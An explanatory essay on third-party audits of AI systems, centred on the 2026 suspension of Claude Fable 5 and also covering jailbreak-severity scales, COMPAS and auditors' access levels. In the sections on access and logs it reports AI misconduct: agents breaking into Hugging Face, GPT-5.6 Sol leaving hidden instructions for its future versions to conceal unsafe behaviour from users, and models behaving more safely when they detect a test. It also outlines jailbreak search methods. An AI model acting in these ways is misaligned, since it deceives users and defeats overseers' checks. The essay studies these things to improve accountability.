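# Third-party audits as a means of resolving disputes over the safety of deployed AI systems

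## What an outside audit is and what it must do to end a dispute

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a body that is neither the company behind the system nor the party complaining about it checks stated claims about the system or the company. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a criterion and reports a conclusion. Financial reporting and food safety already rely on auditors who see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document voluntarily agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is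 safe* (2026).

Settling a dispute is harder than doing a routine check. In a dispute, someone claims that a deployed system is unsafe, the developer denies it, and the objector cannot find out who is right. A dispute of this kind surrounded the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

### Developer, objector and auditor

The developer is the company that builds or operates the disputed system. The objector is the government, regulator or section of the public that disputes the system's safety. The auditor is a third party, separate from both.

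Accountants use much the same three-party arrangement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for checks on matters other than past financial accounts, requires every engagement to have a responsible party, a practitioner who does the checking, and intended users of the report. But this arrangement is looser than a dispute requires. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, allows a company's management to be the responsible party and its own board to be the user, so an assurance report that follows the rules may never reach anyone outside the company.

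The user also has to be definable. According to ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a practitioner who cannot identify the users accepts the work only if a typical user can be identified, because otherwise there may be no way to tell which criteria are suitable. A regulator easily meets this condition, but "the public" may be too varied to have a typical user. One person fears that a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, another that it will encourage a teenager to self-harm, and a criterion written for the first risk doesn't address the second.

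The objector cannot simply inspect the system, partly because training methods and model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds) are trade secrets. Some details are also dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that information about safeguards can help people break them. Even a full set of documents would need experts to interpret it, and few campaign groups employ any. The objector also often lacks the legal power to demand anything. Developers admit outsiders under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings, and NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. Foreign governments are in an even weaker position. Brundage and colleagues think it unlikely that competing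 governments will grant each other deep access, and see independent auditors as possible go-betweens.

### What counts as an audit

The vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. The requirements come first, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

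An evaluation is a measurement in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If the model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, they can judge whether that result is acceptable only once somebody has stated how many tasks would be too many. An audit may include dozens of evaluations, as well as interviews and a good deal of reading.

Inspection means examining an object and determining whether it conforms to requirements, in some cases on professional judgement alone. A physical inspection of an AI developer would cover things such as the locks, staff badges and servers in a data centre. It could show that the model's weights are stored on a well-guarded machine, but not what the model will do when someone asks it for help with a cyberattack.

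Certification is a third party's statement, issued after an audit, that the requirements have been fulfilled. An audit can end without certification, and ISO cautions that such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

Unlike an audit, an incident investigation starts from a harm and works back to its causes, usually with no claim fixed in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An investigation can lead to an audit, and Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger one.

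Writers on AI do not keep to these distinctions. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts evaluations, inspections and monitoring as auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks on the technology and uses "assurance" for those checks combined with checks on process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, prefers "third-party assessments". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses the term for work by outsiders who confirm a developer's work, test the model by their own methods, or only provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. This last kind of help may be useful, but it need not involve checking any claim. An objector who hears that outside experts "assessed" a model therefore has good reason to ask which claim they checked and what they checked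 it against.

Even a proper audit gives limited confidence. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, in which they give an opinion on whether the information is right, from limited assurance, in which they report only whether they found anything suggesting it is materially wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. They also warn of an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that audits guarantee more than auditors have a mandate to establish.

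ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that a safeguard blocked 990 of 1,000 test requests in June, but can only judge whether it is plausible that the safeguard will hold up against the public in December. Objections to a system in use are usually about its future performance.

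### First, second and third parties

A check can be first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on who does it. Suppose a firm wants a loan. If its own finance staff go over the books, that is a first-party check. If the bank sends an accountant, that is a second-party check, because the bank has an interest as a user of the figures. If an audit firm with no stake in the loan examines the accounts and reports on them, that is a third-party check. ISO requires a third party to be independent of whoever provides the object being checked and to have no user interest in it.

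Whether a check is first-, second- or third-party depends on who controls the checker, regardless of who employs them. A consultant who acts for a company and under its control still performs a first-party check. ISO lists regulators who protect consumers and the public as second parties. On that reading, if a government objects to a model and has its own institute test it, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the result is second-party evidence. That evidence may be very good, but the developer can object that the complainant judged its own complaint.

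The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) finds very little true third-party checking, and describes AI safety claims as resting "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. That is somewhat too strong, since CAISI and UK AISI have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Other arrangements are borderline. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations would assess its models and safety work, but Mother Jones reported that OpenAI would in many cases approve the individual assessors and could choose which staff they spoke to. It is arguable whether these powers amount to control in ISO's sense, but they clearly give an objector grounds to question the assessors' independence.

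An auditor can also be independent without being impartial, which ISO defines as being objective about the outcome. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. That complaint would apply even if no developer had ever paid or controlled them.

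### What the auditor examines

"The system" can mean the model weights alone, or it can include the safeguards the developer places around them, such as a classifier that screens requests and blocks the harmful ones. It can also mean the deployed product, which combines the model and its safeguards with the developer's standing instructions and any tools the model can operate. It can even include the company's practices, such as who may approve a release and how well the company protects the weights from theft.

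A result for one of these layers may not hold for another. A developer may give testers a version with few safeguards to learn what the model can do, and that version can behave quite differently from the product on sale. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates assessments of capability from assessments of mitigations. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might confirm that a classifier stops requests for help with biological weapons and conclude that the risk is under control, although a thief could copy the weights and run them without the classifier. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model can do harm through use inside the company, without any public release.

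### Six conditions for ending a dispute

For an audit to end a dispute, all of the following have to hold.

1. The developer and the objector agree on a claim and on the criterion that decides it. Without suitable criteria, as IAASB puts it, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "The model is safe" is vague in just this way.

2. The auditor has enough access, and enough time to use it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's model Astra and got four, NPR reported; a voluntary standard in the field puts the usual need at 20 or more. People matter as well as models. One critic of OpenAI's November programme complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four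 organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to further staff, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet.

3. The method can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 90% of the time. Someone who began at even odds should move, on hearing of a pass, from 50% to about 51% confidence that the system is safe. If the unsafe system passed only 5% of the time, the same news would justify 95%. The 90% and the 5% are miss probabilities, the chance that an audit passes a system which has the flaw.

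4. The system that the auditor tested is the one in use. Developers change their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

5. The objector believes the auditor. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company with some of an employee's access, is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. A sceptic does not have to show that anyone at Accenture is dishonest in order to discount what they report.

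6. Somebody has the authority to act on the result. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", in the words of Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, which appear in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Stein and colleagues recommend that developers commit before an audit to what they will do on each possible result.

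Failure at any one of these leaves the dispute open. An objector can grant that the access was ample and the tests excellent, and still be exactly where they started if they think the developer picked a friendly auditor. The arithmetic is unkind as well: if each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time. (They are hardly independent in practice. A developer who restricts access can also make it harder to confirm which version is live.)

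Ordinary assurance work has to meet fewer conditions than an audit meant to end a dispute. The preconditions in IAASB include suitable criteria, obtainable evidence and a written report, but they don't require that the user will believe the report or that anyone can enforce it. Lenders and company law presumably fill much of that gap for company accounts, but a dispute over an AI system may have nothing comparable.

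An auditor with an ordinary customer's account can show that a developer's claim is false, without seeing the weights, by getting the live product to do something the developer said it would refuse. Restricted access mostly undermines a clean result, which the developer needs to resolve the objection.

### Four kinds of dispute

People who call a system unsafe may disagree with its developer in several ways, often more than one at once. In a dispute over facts, the parties disagree about what the system does or could do, such as whether a particular jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) works on the live product. In a dispute over acceptable risk, they agree on how often a safeguard fails but disagree about whether that is low enough. In a dispute over values, they disagree about which harms count and how much, which is why the Center for Democracy and Technology's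 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. In a dispute over who decides, the objector denies that a particular party, such as the developer, the auditor or the government, has any right to make the decision, whatever the evidence shows.

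## Turning an objection into a claim that can be checked

An auditor cannot test the statement "this system is unsafe" until someone specifies the system, the harm, the baseline for comparison, the threshold and the conditions of use.

The worry that a chatbot helps criminals break into computers might be turned into a claim an auditor could test: with an ordinary paid account and ten hours of effort, a competent programmer can get the product on sale on 1 June to write working attack code for at least 5 of 50 chosen software flaws, none of which any other public model can exploit. These numbers are invented, and the parties could dispute every one of them, but they would do so before the test, when neither side knows which numbers will help its case.

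Small changes to the wording can reverse the result. Without the comparison to other models, the product would probably fail, since many models can write attack code for simple flaws. It would probably also fail if the test gave a thousand hours to a team of specialists instead of ten hours to a programmer. The model without the product's safeguards might fail a test that the product would pass.

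The US government and Anthropic had agreed on hardly any of this when they fell out over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit its model Mythos to a set of technology and security firms, because the model could do great damage if misused. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model of the same class. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 used the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards and was open to anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that block hacking requests as a particularly important safeguard. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

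Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but they did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. At launch, Anthropic claimed only that bypasses would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find.

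In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times that the release was coming and that the government did not object. A Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. This is a stronger claim, and it rests on that one unnamed person.

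On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon told the White House that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter, and that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

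The two sides give different accounts of the next day. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, felt that it had "proof", and imposed controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. People close to Anthropic say there was no begging. They say the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

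At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would now need a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. (Some export-control experts doubt that using a model remotely counts as an export at all.)

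Bloomberg's report on the letter, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), states that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, however, reported that he cited a fear of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the users he feared but gave no evidence that Fable 5 would help them. Anthropic complained of this gap, saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

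### What each side was claiming

The government's case is stronger than Amazon's report suggests. Anthropic itself had held Mythos back as too dangerous for general release, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. Fable 5 contained a Mythos-class model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Evidence that someone had bypassed them was alarming regardless of what the first attempt produced. On this view, the prudent course was to take the product down, find out how extensive the flaw was, and then restore access. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* complained mainly about the company's response, saying it had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough.

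Anthropic based its argument on what the model had produced. Its staff gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic reasoned that if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, the bypass gives an attacker no advantage.

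These arguments address different questions, and the design of Amazon's experiment explains why. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and said in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers had tried their technique on flaws already in public catalogues and on code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Such an experiment can show that the safeguards let a request through, but not how much of the underlying model's skill the technique made available, because the targets were too easy to need much skill. Anthropic's replication is good evidence that these particular outputs were harmless, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about what the technique would yield on harder targets.

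A fairly simple way to test the two positions would have been to collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then count how many Fable 5 found with the reported technique. A score close to Mythos 5's would have supported the administration officials who told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities, while a score close to Opus 4.8's would have supported Anthropic, which maintained that the technique exposed none of those abilities. Anthropic reports no such test in its post of 30 June, and the government does not appear to have published a test of any kind.

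The parties were also using the word "jailbreak" differently, and Anthropic had already had this argument with someone else that week. Shortly after the launch, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a jailbreak, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic considers something a true jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Anyone who uses the word for any answer the model was supposed to refuse will think the company is denying the obvious.

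Anthropic also objected to the threshold, protesting that if a narrow potential jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new model. An administration official partly answered this, telling Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This suggests a rule under which any known bypass is unacceptable once a model is capable enough. The rule is coherent, and it would halt only the most capable models. But officials don't seem to have written it down before they enforced it, and if Anthropic is right that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, no model at that level could satisfy it.

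### Who the third party was

Nobody in the dispute clearly fits the description of a third party.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its report of a flaw is arguably more credible for that reason, because Amazon could lose money by reporting one, while a clean result would have been weak evidence. But Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government, so outsiders could not examine the finding.

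CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's responsibility. That makes CAISI's work second-party evidence at best. CAISI also had a working relationship with the developer, since its predecessor had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Neither tie implies that CAISI's tests were bad, and it may well have had better access than anyone else outside the company.

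CAISI's conclusion is known only from one sentence in Anthropic's post, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a report, a method or any figures of its own on Fable 5. The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the department's decision to pull the model, because the old safeguards were in place at the time. CAISI may have formed its view only after 12 June, or it may have thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong but still too weak for a model this capable. Outsiders can't tell, because they have only the developer's paraphrase of what the objector's tester concluded.

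Moussouris, who was independent of the government, called its response an overreaction. However, Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, and her comments are about the report rather than any test of her own. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, but they were acting as advocates rather than auditors.

The nearest thing to a third-party test came on 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5 had returned. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for less than $300, whereas those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The test specified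 the harm, used the same conditions for every model and measured the result in dollars. Such a test would have been very useful on 12 June, but FAR.AI presumably tested Fable 5 with its later safeguards, so the result cannot show who was right about the earlier ones.

### What ended the dispute

On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". He wrote of "significant progress" in the same letter, which Fortune (2026) quoted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

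By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the figure is based on, and the figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block others. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic accepted this to stop a behaviour that it described in the same post as routine defensive work.

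There were also test results of some sort. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cites his bureau's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The announcement did not include the bureau's reasoning, and Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government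 testers, and computing power for government research.

The parties most likely negotiated a settlement. The classifier was probably a necessary part of it, and each side could cite the tests, but Lutnick tied the lifting to the commitments. Nobody conceded the original point. CNAS described the severity of the jailbreak as contested on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still calling it a borderline case that involved no unusual capability. Customers got the model back, which was presumably what they cared about, but the episode revealed very little about whether Fable 5 had been dangerous between 9 and 12 June.

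### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drew the lesson that the industry needed an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Without one, it argued, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, on which it had been working with partners in its security programme. Assessors score each jailbreak on four counts:

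- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
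- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain score is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, "informational", however broad or easy it is.

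Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month would score as a serious problem, assuming nothing else could find it then, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

The technique in Amazon's report would therefore be a CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, but would score high on both gain and breadth on the account that officials gave Fox Business. The scale would have narrowed the dispute from whether the jailbreak was "serious" to something a tester could measure. That would have been progress, though it would not have settled the matter. The government might still hesitate to adopt a scale that Anthropic helped to draft and that would rate the technique as insignificant on Anthropic's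 account.

The moving baseline is the part most open to objection. It makes sense for defenders, who lose a useful tool whenever a developer blocks something that attackers can get elsewhere. But it also lets a careless competitor lower everybody's scores. If a rival releases a strong model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe, although Fable 5 has not changed. A regulator who worries about the total help available to attackers, rather than the amount added by one product, will want a different comparison.

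CNAS proposed its own four measures in the same month as the suspension. Two are close to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on and how many people could reproduce it. The third is how dangerous the resulting content is, taking into account whether people could get it anyway, but without a rule that stops the scoring at zero. The fourth is whether the technique still works over long autonomous tasks or only in a single exchange. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on other developers' models. That would at least have supplied the missing experiment, though the government would still have been testing its own complaint.

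In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but notes that nobody has confirmed a connection beyond Anthropic being a founding member of the Forum. Like the draft, the framework has four scores from zero to three, a moving baseline, and a dominant role for capability gain. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if the model can then carry out attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. The June dispute lacked this comparison, between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

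Even a finished scale would not settle which rating justifies taking a product off the market. The government finalised its own testing framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential and that nobody had to publish the results of the reviews. The public therefore could not tell what standard the government was applying.

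### When both sides have measured correctly

Better definitions would have helped with Fable 5, but in the dispute over COMPAS, both sides had precise definitions and the same data and still disagreed. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

*Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, was published in 2016. It compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten people rated higher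 risk reoffended, whether they were Black or white.

Both sets of figures were right. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained how that could be in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. Northpointe relied on PPV, and ProPublica relied on FPR.

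The identity follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. With an FNR of 0.4, the score flags 60% of them, or 300. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in all, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 0.4, with everything else unchanged. The score flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders. They make up 60% of the 400 people flagged, so the other 160 are flagged wrongly. With 600 non-reoffenders in the group, the false positive rate is 160/600, or about 27%. The score treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's measure and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but a non-reoffender in the first group is 1.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

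The vendor could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% to match, but with the PPV still at 0.6, that group's false negative rate would have to fall from 40% to 10%, which would move the gap to the false negative rates. As long as the base rates differ and the score produces both false positives and false negatives, no redesign can make all three measures equal across the groups.

One objection is that the base rates may be unreliable. Courts and researchers see arrests rather than crimes, and if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in rates comes from policing. This objection is reasonable, and an auditor could investigate it. But correcting the rates would remove the conflict only if the corrected rates were equal.

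An auditor can calculate every quantity in the formula and confirm that both parties calculated correctly. But calculation can't settle whether a court owes more to the defendant who will not reoffend but risks being wrongly flagged, or to the judge who needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, because that is a dispute over values. Once a legislature or a court has chosen a measure, the auditor can test the system against it.

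### A dispute over who decides

An audit could have done even less to resolve Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 3 March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting it as a supplier. An auditor could measure how often a model mistakes a civilian for a combatant, which would help in judging whether a particular weapon is a good idea. That measurement would not show whether a supplier may limit how an army uses its product, or whether that choice belongs to the army, Congress or the courts. By June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed, one department had deemed Anthropic's technology too dangerous for the government's own use and another had deemed it too dangerous for foreigners. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser,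 insisted that the earlier dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. Anyone who doubted him had a reason to distrust the government's safety objection to Fable 5 before looking at any evidence about the model.

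## What auditors are allowed to see

Even with an agreed definition, a third party would have needed access to Mythos 5 to resolve the dispute over Fable 5. Measuring how much of Mythos 5's hacking skill the reported technique made available required a comparison with Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic let only a few trusted partners use. Because developers control how much outsiders see, they largely determine which claims outsiders can check.

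In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need to look inside the model and know how the company built it. At the time, most auditors of leading AI systems could only send queries and read the answers. Casper and colleagues also wanted every audit report to state what access the auditor had, because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing that. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argued that evaluators have to examine a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

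### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access types requests into the system and reads the responses, as a customer does. This can be enough to disprove a developer's claim, and it lets the auditor test the complete product, including the classifiers and standing instructions around the model.

The auditor cannot test the product's components separately. If the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier that intercepted the request. This matters to someone disputing the product's safety, because a model that depends on the classifier will help anyone who finds a way around it.

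The auditor also can't try every request. Some jailbreaks work by adding a string of odd-looking text to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. If a model recognises 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible strings of just 20 tokens, and a black-box auditor has to search them largely by trial and error. If the audit finds no jailbreak, an objector can reasonably wonder whether the auditor missed a string that works. Asking the model to explain its refusals doesn't help much, since its explanation may not match the computation that produced them.

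### Grey-box access

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Customers see only the selected token. An auditor with grey-box access might also see the probabilities, or some other part of the model's internal workings.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer with "Certainly". A black-box auditor would have to ask 10,000 times, on average, to see this once. A grey-box auditor can read the probability after asking once and check whether it rises in the next version of the model. This helps the auditor judge how close the model came to complying, which a list of refusals does not show.

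The probability that a reply will begin with "Certainly" is only a hint of what follows, because the model can begin that way and go on to write something useless. An auditor also can't tell from it why the model favors one reply over another. The developer chooses which internal information to release, and if it shows only the five most likely tokens, the auditor may never see the relevant one.

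### White-box access

An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights and can read its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. The auditor can also change the activations and see how this affects the model.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for jailbreaks much more efficiently, because the weights can be used to calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability of a harmful answer. The auditor tries a few hundred of the substitutions that look most promising, keeps the best and repeats the process, rather than guessing among 10^100 strings.

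The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples. If a model that seemed unable to write attack code does so after a little extra training, it probably had the ability already and the safeguards had hidden it. The auditor has to keep the examples few, or the training may teach the model something new. A thief who stole the weights could also fine-tune the model, so this is a good way to find out what a theft would put at risk.

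White-box access also lets auditors study how the model arrives at its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators increasingly need such access because some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave more safely in the test. An auditor who can see the model's activations may be able to notice this.

Access to all of a model's weights does not let an auditor fully understand the model, because researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large one. An auditor who looks for deceptive reasoning and finds none has therefore learned fairly little. The auditor also cannot tell from the weights what happened during training, who uses the model inside the company, or whether customers get the same version.

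### Documents, logs and staff

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how a company developed and deployed a system, such as its code, training data, internal test results and design documents.

Documents let an auditor follow the developer's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions concealed anything important, which a public reader could not. But for many of Anthropic's claims, the reviewers had to assume that the company was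 answering in good faith. They acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

Logs are harder to dispute because a computer usually writes them as events happen. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor who tested only the finished model might never have learned of this. Training records also help an auditor interpret a good test score. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety research group, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports his view that only someone with the training data can find out whether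 the developer trained the model to pass that test.

The quantity of logs makes them hard to audit. Mother Jones reported that the outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

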